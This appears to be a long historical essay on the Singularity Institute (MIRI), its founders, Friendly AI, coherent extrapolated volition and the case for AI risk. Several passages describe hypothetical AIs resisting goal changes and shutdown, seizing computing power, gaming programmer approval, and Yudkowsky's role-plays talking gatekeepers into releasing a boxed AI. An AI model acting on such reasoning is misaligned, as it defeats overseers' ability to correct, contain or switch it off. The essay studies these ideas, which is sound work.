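# The Singularity Institute and the rationality movement it built, from 2000 to 2026

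## What the Singularity Institute was and the ideas it started from

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was then twenty, founded it in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013 and is based in Berkeley, California. The founders wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans at almost every kind of thinking. By 2003 Yudkowsky had decided that such a mind would not hold human values unless someone worked out how to give it those values, and the Institute took up that problem instead. Few outsiders saw a problem. Yudkowsky blamed much of this on ordinary bad reasoning, so he began teaching people to reason better. In his book *Rationality* (2015) he recalled that after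 years of getting bogged down he "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". "Recursed" is a programming term, which here means setting a task aside to deal first with another that it depends on.

The Institute has since almost reversed its position. MIRI now describes human extinction as the default outcome of building superintelligence. It calls for a halt to AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

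### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The Institute's central idea was 35 years old when the Institute opened. The British statistician I. J. Good set it out in a few sentences, as Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and the reasoning goes like this:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every human, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
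2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers still, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many later quotations leave out this condition, but most of the Institute's later work concerned it. Good was more hopeful than worried. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that one would exist before 2000. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced the idea of an intelligence explosion to an earlier paper by Good, from 1959,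 and found that Alan Turing had said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control.

The claim that the machine would out-design its makers is close to true by definition, but the claim that this would cause an explosion is not. A machine could be a better engineer than any human and still find each improvement harder to make than the last, in which case progress would slow down. In an essay for the Institute's blog, Yudkowsky (2007) compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement in intelligence leads on average to *k* further improvements of about the same size. One initial improvement then yields 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … in total. If *k* is 0.9, the sum is 10 and the process dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until it meets some physical barrier. Good's four steps don't establish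 whether *k* is above or below 1.

There may also be more than one such number. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a much later analysis, separates the feedback loop into AI improving software, AI improving chip technology and AI improving chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it only requires training new models, while the production loop requires building factories. Software improvements might be too weak to cause runaway progress alone, but strong enough when combined with better chips. "Explosion" could therefore refer to quite different speeds of change.

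### What Vinge added

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, gave Good's idea its popular name and a date. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: a computer might become superhumanly intelligent, a large network might "wake up" together with its users, people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depended on better hardware, and he based the date mainly on the steady trend in computing power.

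Vinge expected an abrupt change by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die, but humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such simulations much faster still would be roughly as far beyond us as we are beyond other animals. He called the transition a singularity, a point past which our existing models of the world stop working. Stanislaw Ulam had recalled in 1958 that the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "singularity" in human history, though von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress, not superhuman minds.

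Vinge also thought Good had not followed his idea to its disturbing conclusion, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge did not think people could keep it locked up. He asked readers to imagine being prisoners whose jailers think a million times more slowly than they do. Given years of subjective time, a prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. Nor did he think people could rely on strict rules built into the machine, because rules tight enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would build the unrestricted version. Laws against the technology would likewise only ensure that somebody else built it first. He named human extinction as one possible result.

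These are arguments from analogy, as Vinge admitted about his picture of what follows the Singularity. He also described how he might be wrong. If engineers could not automate design as it grew more complex, hardware progress would level off, leaving the world with very powerful computers in which nothing ever "woke up".

### Three meanings of "Singularity"

By the time the Institute was holding conferences with "Singularity" in their name, people were using the word for several different ideas. Yudkowsky sorted these into three schools, each with a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

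| Meaning | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change keeps speeding up | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can date future inventions fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict what a mind smarter than their own will do | Vernor Vinge |
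| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds are better at making minds smarter | The loop runs away and ends in superintelligence | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099 assumes that the future is predictable, which contradicts the strong event-horizon claim. They also assume that progress will keep its present pattern after machines take over the research, but an intelligence explosion would break that pattern.

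This classification does not quite fit Vinge, who used a hardware trend to date his Singularity but also called an "intellectual runaway" its essence. Still, the distinction matters for understanding the Institute, whose argument was Good's. That argument could fail even if technology kept accelerating, or hold even if Kurzweil's curves proved worthless. The Institute also could not accept the strong form of the event horizon, in which nothing can be known in advance about how a superintelligence will behave, because there would then be little point in trying to give one good goals.

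### The mailing lists of the 1990s

The founders came across these ideas on an email list, where two of them also met each other. Its subscribers were mostly transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. The list came from a branch of transhumanism that called itself extropian. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defined "extropy" as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Max More and a friend who wrote as T. O. Morrow started a magazine on these themes in 1988, with a first print run of 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*. The email list followed in 1991. The Observer (1995) described a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians crammed into an apartment in Culver City, California. Bostrom (2005), in *A History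 of Transhumanist Thought*, judged the list perhaps the most important thing the extropians made. He thought transhumanist email discussion was very uneven in quality, but at its best well ahead of anything then in print.

Yudkowsky had come across this world at ten or eleven, in a humorous book about it by Ed Regis. Sabine Atkins wrote to the list in *Introducing another Atkins* (2000) that she had subscribed since late 1998 and had met her husband Brian there.

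At seventeen, Yudkowsky was already making his own version of the argument. In *Nanotechnology*, a message in the list's archive, Yudkowsky (1996) put the Singularity at about 2025, and one can reconstruct the arithmetic. He assumed that the human brain performed 10¹⁷ operations a second and the computers of the day 10¹², a gap of 100,000 times, or about 17 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, computers would match brains around 2021. From then on computers would do the research themselves, so each doubling of their speed would halve the time to the next. Intervals of 18 months, 9 months, 4½ months and so on without end add up to 36 months, so computing power "goes to infinity" three years after computers match brains.

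This argument mixes two of the schools that Yudkowsky later insisted on separating, since it gets its date from a hardware trend and its infinity from a feedback loop. It also assumes that chip factories speed up at the same rate as the researchers, which is hard to believe. In the same message, Yudkowsky called the arguments "totally implausible" and said they erred in both directions.

The list did include serious critics, among them the economist Robin Hanson. He invited 34 people, including Good and Yudkowsky, to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and a two-week open debate on the list followed (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). In the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson used two facts to challenge the idea that faster processors mean faster progress. Growth had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years while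 human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much change in the rate of growth. Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that computers still supplied too small a share of the world's thinking to show up in the figures. Hanson answered that even when they supplied most of it, present trends implied a doubling perhaps every two years, which might fall well short of what Vinge had in mind.

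Finney objected to the idea of an event horizon, which people often explained by saying that we will understand posthuman minds no better than insects understand us. He argued that even a very crude model of a superior creature can be partly right, since butterflies manage to avoid humans, and lice and cockroaches thrive on us.

Vinge then claimed only that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued progress, and that what followed would be harder to understand than past advances. Hanson gave up in some exasperation. He took Vinge to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans did, and complained that Vinge would not defend his views about how soon or how fast. That complaint seems fair, and most of the later argument depended on the question of speed.

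Yudkowsky wanted less debate and more action. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, announced a mailing list for "Singularitarians", who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. Members could use a subject tag for messages pointing out a "rational error" in someone else's post, and were asked to name the fallacy. Another list, SL4, opened in February 2000 for the most startling ideas about the future, and the Institute followed that summer. A list member asked whether the Institute would study the Singularity or exercise a belief system. Yudkowsky answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence," and Brian Atkins (2000) quoted this with approval in a reply on the list.

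### The psychology of error and the two kinds of rationality

The interest in reasoning errors grew as the Institute looked for people who could help. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that Yudkowsky told SL4 in April 2003 that he was planning a book on rationality to attract talent. In the memoir *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, an early member recalls that the volunteers did not seem to lack intelligence but did not know how to think well, and that nobody was sure why.

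Yudkowsky drew much of his diagnosis from the work of the Israeli psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. From the early 1970s they studied heuristics, the mental shortcuts people use to judge what is likely, and cognitive biases, the systematic errors these shortcuts produce. In their best-known experiment, published in 1983, they described a woman named Linda as 31 years old, single, outspoken, and a former philosophy student with a strong concern for social justice. They then asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two statements A and B, the probability of "A and B" is never higher than the probability of A. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to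 people judging by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist, so the added detail makes the second answer seem to fit her better, even though it makes that answer less likely to be true.

Critics, notably the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, have objected that "probable" has several meanings in everyday speech and that the students may have answered a different and more sensible question. Tversky and Kahneman found that people made the mistake less often in a similar problem when asked how many people out of 100 would fit each description, so the size of the error depends a good deal on the wording. Even so, many errors lean in a predictable direction, which is the finding that impressed Yudkowsky. A person might therefore learn to notice and correct them, which psychologists call debiasing. Yudkowsky took probability theory as the standard of correct belief, above all Bayes' theorem, the rule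 for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

Rationality in the Institute's sense covered action as well as belief. Yudkowsky's essay *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* defines epistemic rationality as systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs, and instrumental rationality as systematically achieving one's values. He compares epistemic rationality to drawing a map that matches the territory. If you believe there is a bookcase where none exists, you will be disappointed when you go to fetch a book. Rationally Speaking's *Confusion over two kinds of rationality* (2012) notes that people often forget the distinction, and that many also use "irrational" to mean emotional or just wrong.

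A person can have accurate beliefs and still fail to act on them, like a smoker who wants a long life and knows the health statistics. A course might therefore make people better at reaching their goals without making their beliefs more accurate, or the reverse, so evidence of one improvement is not evidence of the other.

### The organisations

Four organisations appear throughout this history, and the later ones grew out of the earlier.

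- The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (2000), which took the name MIRI in 2013, came out of the extropian and SL4 mailing lists.
- LessWrong (2009) is a community forum. It grew from the essays that Yudkowsky began writing in 2006 for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Hanson.
- The Center for Applied Rationality, or CFAR (2012), is a nonprofit that runs multi-day workshops. It grew out of the Institute's early attempts to teach LessWrong's readers in person.
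- Lightcone Infrastructure (2021) is the name that LessWrong's staff took, according to the EA Forum, when they broadened their work to other projects for the rationality community and the future of humanity.

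## 2000 to 2004: from building a superintelligence to making one safe

Yudkowsky had already written most of the Institute's plans when he and the Atkinses founded it on 27 July 2000. The first version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his design for a machine mind, dates from 1998. On 1 January 2000 he published *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy, and *The Singularitarian Principles*, written for people who shared the goal. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he declared large parts of the strategy obsolete on 1 September, five weeks after the founding, because a new version of the design had changed his approach.

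Yudkowsky wanted to build a program he called a seed AI. Programmers would make it just clever enough to understand and improve its own source code, which would start Good's feedback loop. He thought people were badly equipped for programming. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) compared a human programmer to a painter born without a visual cortex, who has to reason out where each dot of paint should go. He thought a seed AI might perceive code as directly as we perceive a landscape. In July 2001 the Institute started a programming language called Flare for building the seed AI, but cancelled it in 2003.

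### Why Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to be good

At first the AI's goals were a side issue. In September 2000 Yudkowsky took a break from *Coding a Transhuman AI* to write what he expected to be a small subpaper about them. He announced the first version in April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001). The subpaper was 740 kilobytes long, compared with 360 for the rest of the design.

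Yudkowsky later explained why he had come to the problem so late. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he recalled making a "huge philosophical blunder about how morality worked" at sixteen. He had concluded that he only needed to build a powerful self-improving mind and "wave it cheerily on its way". The reasoning is understandable. If right and wrong are facts, a mind far cleverer than ours should be better than we are at discovering them, just as it would be better at physics. It would then do what is right without needing guidance from its makers.

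The last step of the argument is the problem, because people often know that something is wrong and do it anyway, and a machine might understand human morality perfectly without being motivated by it. The argument needs a moral truth that would motivate any mind that understood it, whatever that mind had wanted before. In *Creating Friendly AI* Yudkowsky described this as wanting a meaning of life "that can be explained to a rock". He would have been glad to find one, but he no longer wanted to rely on it. The Institute later argued for the opposite view, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently.

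Two footnotes in the book describe how he changed his mind. For a year or two he had thrown out every value he could not justify from the ground up, until his only remaining reason for doing anything was the possibility that an objective morality existed and that somebody might find it. Then he realised that even if an objective morality existed, a mind might need to start with some of the right values to discover it. In that case the builders would have to supply those values rather than leave everything to the machine. Once he was thinking about which values to supply, he could also accept that there might be no objective morality, and ask what would still be worth wanting.

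The change took some time. Yudkowsky wrote that he was twenty when he first admitted there was a problem, so before mid-September 2000. In tax filings for its first years, the Institute already gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. MIRI, however, dates its change of direction to 2000 to 2003. In 2001 Yudkowsky still took objective morality seriously enough to want an AI that could cope whether or not such a morality existed. By 2004 he thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a single grand theory of right action to be found.

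### *Creating Friendly AI*

The finished book, *Creating Friendly AI*, came out in June 2001. It defines a Friendly AI as one that can make plans in the real world, and that helps people and does not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. Yudkowsky therefore ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI is stupid or misinformed. He also assumed that nobody could restrain it by force. In role-plays that began in 2002, he played a boxed AI and talked volunteer gatekeepers into letting him out. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on it, the book is about how an AI's goals should be organised, and mostly leaves aside how to make the AI intelligent and exactly what its goals should be.

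The basic distinction is between supergoals, which the AI wants for their own sake, and subgoals, which it wants only because it expects them to lead to a supergoal. The AI values a subgoal according to the value of the outcome it predicts and the probability of that outcome. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, outcome A is worth 14.81 to the AI and event E has an 83% chance of causing A, so E is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. If the AI learns that E does not lead to A, E loses that value. An AI's actions therefore depend on its beliefs as much as on its goals. For example, an AI that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire.

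Yudkowsky wanted Friendliness to be the AI's only supergoal, rather than the first-ranked of several goals. The AI would improve itself, for instance, only because it expected a smarter Friendly AI to do more good. A traffic-control AI that treated congestion as bad in itself might run over pedestrians to keep the cars moving, not out of malice but because it had no notion that pedestrians matter. If it disliked congestion only because people want to get where they are going, it would have no reason to run over pedestrians.

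Much of the book warns against imagining an AI as a person. A human who is punched on the nose gets angry and hits back. A very young AI might conclude only that it should not stand there next time. An older one, knowing that people usually act on purpose, might ask whether the punch was necessary and whether it should punch itself from time to time. To arrive at retaliation unaided, an AI would have to work out that the attacker meant to harm it, that the two were something like opponents in a game, and that hitting back would discourage other attackers. Humans skip this reasoning because evolution gave them a reflex to retaliate. Such reflexes are complicated machinery and will not appear in a program by accident.

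Yudkowsky made the same argument about selfishness, resentment and the wish to overthrow one's masters. He thought AI could still be dangerous, but that its makers should prevent this by building a mind that was not hostile. Films, he thought, had instead taught people to worry about slave revolts, and so to pile up safeguards against a hostile mind. In his view, if an AI ever wanted to get round its safeguards, its makers had already failed. He joked that a programmer who started to think in terms of "controlling" the AI should lose his licence.

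This is convincing about anger but less so about conflict in general, since the book itself contains an example of an AI that opposes its makers without any human emotions.

### An AI that doubts its own goals

In that example an AI has three supergoals and is certain of all of them. Its programmers decide that the third was a mistake and try to delete it. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue all three goals if it stops them, but only two if it lets them go ahead. It stops them because it would achieve less of what it now wants if its goals changed, and resentment plays no part.

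Yudkowsky proposed making the AI uncertain about its supergoals. It would treat "Friendliness" as the name of something outside itself, and its current description of Friendliness as a best guess. He called this external reference semantics. The AI would then treat what the programmers say as evidence about what Friendliness actually is. As an example, he imagined 100,000 possible worlds. Some action is Friendly in 90,000 of them, and the programmers mistakenly object to it in only 9 of those. The action is unFriendly in the other 10,000, and they object in 9,000 of those. The programmers therefore object in 9,009 worlds, and the action is unFriendly in 9,000 of them. If the AI hears an objection, its confidence that the action is unFriendly rises from 10% to 99.9%.

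An AI of this kind would also want to stay in contact with its programmers. If its plan has a 90% chance of fitting its description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has only about an 81% chance of being Friendly. The programmers can provide better information, which would raise that figure.

Two further mechanisms were supposed to deal with deeper mistakes:

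- "Shapers" are the principles and habits of thought that lie behind a person's moral judgments. Suppose a programmer tells the AI that some harmless practice is wrong, because he wrongly believes that it causes suffering. The AI should keep his concern about suffering, correct the fact, and drop the verdict. Where a programmer feels sure of a judgment but cannot say why, he can mark it as an "anchor", and the AI should then try to find out what produced it.
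- "Causal validity" extends this to the AI's whole design. Someone who means to type "friendly" and sees "frq" on the screen deletes the q, because it was no part of the plan. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to look at its own code in the same way, as the work of people who were trying to make something and may have slipped. If they later decided that his entire theory of goals was wrong, the AI should be able to agree and rewrite itself.

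He illustrated the need for all this with a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. An AI with fixed goals starts turning the universe into copies of the programmer, and refuses to change its mind because that would mean fewer copies. A second AI has the programmer's satisfaction as its highest goal, so it offers to rewire his brain until he is satisfied. A third understands that his words are only a guide to what he wants and gladly accepts correction, but only after it has transformed the Midwest. The fourth reflects that it has been wrong before and that a ten-second delay would do little harm, so it asks him first.

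It is hard to say how much of this would work, because the book contains no program and no proof. Yudkowsky saw some of the difficulties himself. The AI believes its programmers are reliable mainly because they told it so, and if it comes to suspect them for its own reasons, more assurances from them won't help. He therefore insisted that they never lie to it. He also warned that calling a number a "probability" does not make it one. A carelessly built AI might treat the programmers' approval as its goal and find easier ways to get it. A further problem is that uncertainty gives the AI a reason to listen only while it thinks the programmers know something it does not. Once it believed it had learned everything they could teach, it could have the same motive as the AI with three fixed goals.

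Yudkowsky was nevertheless optimistic. He said the design was meant to tolerate "ludicrous amounts of programmer error", far more than he thought it would have to. The table of contents marks regulation and giving up the technology with minus signs, and selective support with a plus sign.

By 2004 he thought the book had not got the theory right, "not even close", though he could see in it the beginnings of his later view. He still wanted an AI's goals to be correctable, but he made fun of the names he had invented for this. He had imagined a friendly mind that shared its maker's will. He now described something more impersonal, a "Really Powerful Optimization Process", and thought that small technical errors would be fatal. For example, an AI trained to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He had also been a libertarian who would forbid anyone to affect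 another person even slightly without permission, but he was no longer sure that this was right.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Creating Friendly AI* had been vague about what Friendliness was. It proposed combining the traits that nearly all humans share, in the hope that selfish wishes would cancel out, because each person's favour someone different, while altruistic wishes would add up. The 2004 essay developed this into a proposal that the AI should carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), meaning what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together. The AI should act on these wishes where they agree.

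Yudkowsky illustrated "volition" with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B. Fred chose A, but in an obvious sense he wants B, and giving him A would not help him much. The AI would make the same kind of correction on a far larger scale, allowing for what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, and for the kind of people they wish to be. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but sincerely hopes to become someone who does not hate, the killing is probably not part of his volition.

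Three terms describe how such a prediction can go wrong.

- *Spread* is unpredictability. There may be only a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can know today.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If you get the banana you will not want it, and if you do not get it you will complain.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. Fred would accept the point about box B at once, so the distance is short. At a long distance he would find his own extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

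When people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the AI would give strong, settled wishes more weight than weak or muddled ones, so 10% of humanity might outweigh 60%. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but an invented example shows the idea. Six of ten villagers want to drain a marsh because they think its air causes fever, and the other four want to keep it because they fish there. A vote would drain it. The AI knows that mosquitoes carry the fever and that there are other ways to get rid of them. If the six knew this, four of them would stop caring about the marsh. The other two would still want the land for farming, with a strength of 3 out of 10, but they would also miss the birds, so their muddled wish counts for half. The total for draining is 2 × 3 × ½ = 3. The four who fish want to keep the marsh with a strength of 8, for a total of 4 × 8 = 32, so the AI would keep it.

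The AI would also need more agreement to do something than to prevent it. Suppose there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons that make no sense to us now. Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the wishes were too chaotic to read, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

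He had second thoughts about these weighing rules within two days, and left both versions in the essay. CEV was meant to be an "initial dynamic", a first procedure that would mainly work out what procedure humanity would prefer and then replace itself with that one. He worried that rules forcing compromise might make it too hard to replace, and now thought they belonged in a possible design for society afterwards. He also said he might scrap the whole proposal in 2005, but he did not. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, keeps the main idea but recommends it only to people who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI with a complicated target.

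### Whose wishes, and do they agree?

The essay starts from the people alive when the AI begins its work, and leaves their extrapolated selves to decide whether chimpanzees should have a say. Yudkowsky wanted to keep the programmers from favouring themselves. To show why they should agree, he asked what advice you would give terrorists who were writing a superintelligence and honestly wanted not to ruin the future. Telling them to adopt your values would be useless, because they would tell you to adopt theirs. You might persuade them to consult the wiser selves of everybody on Earth, and if so, he argued, you should do the same.

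Yudkowsky called it "a real possibility" that 80% of humanity might turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation, and vote to strip the other 20% of their say. This passage troubled Christian Rovner, the Institute's volunteer coordinator, who would have preferred to let each person's volition govern only that person. Yudkowsky replied that humanity could move from a collective procedure to an individual one but not back again, so the collective one was the safer place to start. He also refused to include a bill of rights, because he thought that if he wrote ten rights he would get at least three wrong. His one protection against a terrible result was a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would approve or reject the predicted outcome, though he was not certain that the final theory would need one.

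It is also unclear whether people would agree more as they became wiser. Yudkowsky thought they would, partly because many quarrels rest on factual mistakes, and partly because people hate different groups but can share goodwill toward everyone. Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, for example, while Gandhi loved everyone. A contributor to the online discussion *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argued that each step of extrapolation makes agreement harder, because people's ideals differ more than their everyday wishes, which daily life constrains. The contributor suggested first finding out what people agree on and then extrapolating.

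Nobody has the evidence to settle this. Yudkowsky's belief that most people want to be better than they are came from intuition, and he himself called it "worthless reasoning". His fallback was that the project should fail harmlessly if the AI found that humanity wants nothing in common. That precaution is sensible, but it means CEV may not answer the question it was designed for. It might also be impossible to make the prediction ethically, since a sufficiently detailed model of a person could itself be a person. Yudkowsky hoped that rougher predictions about whole populations would be enough, and asked readers to raise the matter again in a year.

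### Who consented?

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, raised a different objection in an October 2026 debate with Liron Shapira on his programme *Doom Debates*. She argued that Yudkowsky had left out humanity's consent and had never asked whether it was acceptable to "usurp the entire world by making the singularity". She described the plan as a coup, in which his team would have built an AI and used it for a "pivotal act", a decisive step to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Shapira answered that CEV already includes enough consent because it follows what people would want, and that Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as he got closer. Elmore replied that there was plenty of evidence he would not have.

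Shapira's first answer has some force as a defence of what the AI would do once it was running, because a working CEV would stop if people would object to being governed by their extrapolated wishes. But Elmore was asking about the decision to switch it on, and the essay supports her on that point. In the essay, the programmers choose the starting procedure and may appoint the Last Judge, without ever asking the public. Yudkowsky conceded that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

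Yudkowsky also held that in ordinary life, Fred's disagreement is final once he has heard the argument, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to serve Fred's real wishes over his protests. He exempted AIs because they might predict Fred far more reliably. But the people who start the AI are in much the same position as the politician, since they act on Fred's behalf before any reliable prediction exists. Yudkowsky's defence was that the work was urgent, because careless programmers were likely to destroy everyone if careful ones did not build an AI first. Elmore would deal with the urgency by halting development, and would leave what comes next to public deliberation.

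## 2005 to 2012: the case that superintelligence would be dangerous by default

The Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. That December Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, offered to match up to $100,000 in donations to it, and two months later he joined its board of advisers. In May 2006 the Institute held the first Singularity Summit, a one-day conference at Stanford University. It held one every year until 2012, when Singularity University took over the event. The Institute was still small in November 2009, when an intern discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803 from it, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

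Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting a company called DeepMind to build general AI, both spoke at the 2010 Summit in San Francisco. They hoped to meet Thiel and did so at a party at his house, where Hassabis, a former child chess prodigy, began by talking about chess. Thiel's fund became DeepMind's first major investor. The Summit's organisers feared careless attempts to build superintelligence, but their conference had helped one of the leading attempts find funding. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

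### Four premises

In these years the Institute and its allies worked out the argument that most people now associate with it. It has four premises:

1. Intelligence explosion: once machines can do AI research as well as people can, machine intelligence will probably rise quickly and far beyond ours.
2. Orthogonality: a mind of almost any intelligence can have almost any final goal, so making a machine cleverer does not make it good.
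3. Instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals have reasons to seek the same means, such as survival and resources, and people need many of those resources too.
4. Complexity and fragility of value: what people care about is complicated, and a future shaped by a slightly wrong version of it could be almost worthless.

If all four are true, a superintelligence whose makers have not solved the problem of its goals will probably take what it needs from us and use it for something nobody would want. The danger is "by default" because a good outcome is possible only if somebody solves that problem first.

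### Why machines might pull far ahead

Yudkowsky (2006) gave his fullest statement of the case in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Milan Ćirković. The chapter touches on all four premises but is most useful on the intelligence explosion.

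Yudkowsky thought the village idiot and Einstein would sit almost at the same point on a scale of intelligence that included mice and chimpanzees, though people tend to picture the two as opposite extremes. An AI could therefore look stupid for decades and then pass quickly through the whole human range. He also thought people underrate what intelligence can do because they associate it with books. Sotala's *Why care about artificial intelligence?* quotes him pointing out that few chief executives are chimpanzees, and that social skills and enthusiasm are cognitive too.

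In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who became the Institute's executive director in 2011, and Anna Salamon, who later co-founded CFAR, added a list of advantages a machine would have over a brain. Signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than about 75 metres a second, while electronic signals can approach the speed of light. A program can also spread to more hardware, without having to fit inside a skull as a brain does. Raising and training a human expert takes decades, while copying a program with the same skills would take perhaps minutes.

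These points make it easy to believe that machines could surpass people, but they are much weaker evidence about how long this would take or whether one machine would leave all the others behind. Hanson attacked this part of the argument.

### Clever minds with foolish goals

Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis and gave its standard defence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. That skill does not determine which ends a system pursues. Reversing one sign in a chess program's code can turn it from finding the move most likely to win to finding the move most likely to lose, which takes just as much skill. Bostrom saw no reason why a superintelligence's main goal could not be to count the grains of sand on a beach or to make as many paperclips as possible.

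A machine could be better than we are at engineering and strategy, the abilities that would make it dangerous, without ever noticing that paperclips are a silly goal. Bostrom allowed that there may be a richer kind of rationality that includes moral insight, but a machine could be dangerous without it. Many critics accept this much. Caplan (2016), an economist who rejects the Institute's conclusion, agreed straight away that AIs are not "automatically nice" when he answered a list of Yudkowsky's premises.

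However, the orthogonality thesis only describes which minds are possible. Engineers do not pick possible minds at random, and they will presumably try to build helpful ones. The thesis refutes the argument that we needn't worry because intelligence brings goodness with it, which was Yudkowsky's own view as a teenager, but it gives no reason to expect bad goals. The Institute's case for expecting them relied on the claim that human values are complex and fragile.

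### Why a chess robot might resist the off switch

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made the case for what Bostrom later called instrumental convergence. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, asks what harm could come from a robot that only wants to play good chess. If the robot can reason about itself and the world, it can work out the following:

- It will play no more chess if someone switches it off, so it should prevent that.
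- If someone gives it a different goal it will play less chess in future, so it should protect the goal it has.
- It would play better with more computing power, so it should get more, perhaps by breaking into other machines.

Nobody programmed any of this in, and the robot need not fear death or enjoy power. Scientific American printed a simpler version, in which a robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off. Yudkowsky wrote, in the best-known line of his chapter, that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but that they are made of atoms it could use for something else.

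Omohundro also expected such machines to become more consistent over time. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the text of his conference talk, he imagines asking the chess-playing machine to play checkers as well. The machine then has to decide how much each game matters, and it can record the answer in a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. A machine without one might prefer chess to checkers, checkers to Go, and Go to chess. It could then pay a little for each swap and end up poorer, with the game it started with. A machine that could inspect itself would have a reason to remove such loops.

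Omohundro discussed some exceptions. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, says that a criminal machine may accept "rehabilitation" and add respect for the law to its goals, because it would achieve even less of what it wants in confinement. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds that an AI would not try to grow if it wanted to consume as few resources as possible, or to be as stupid as possible.

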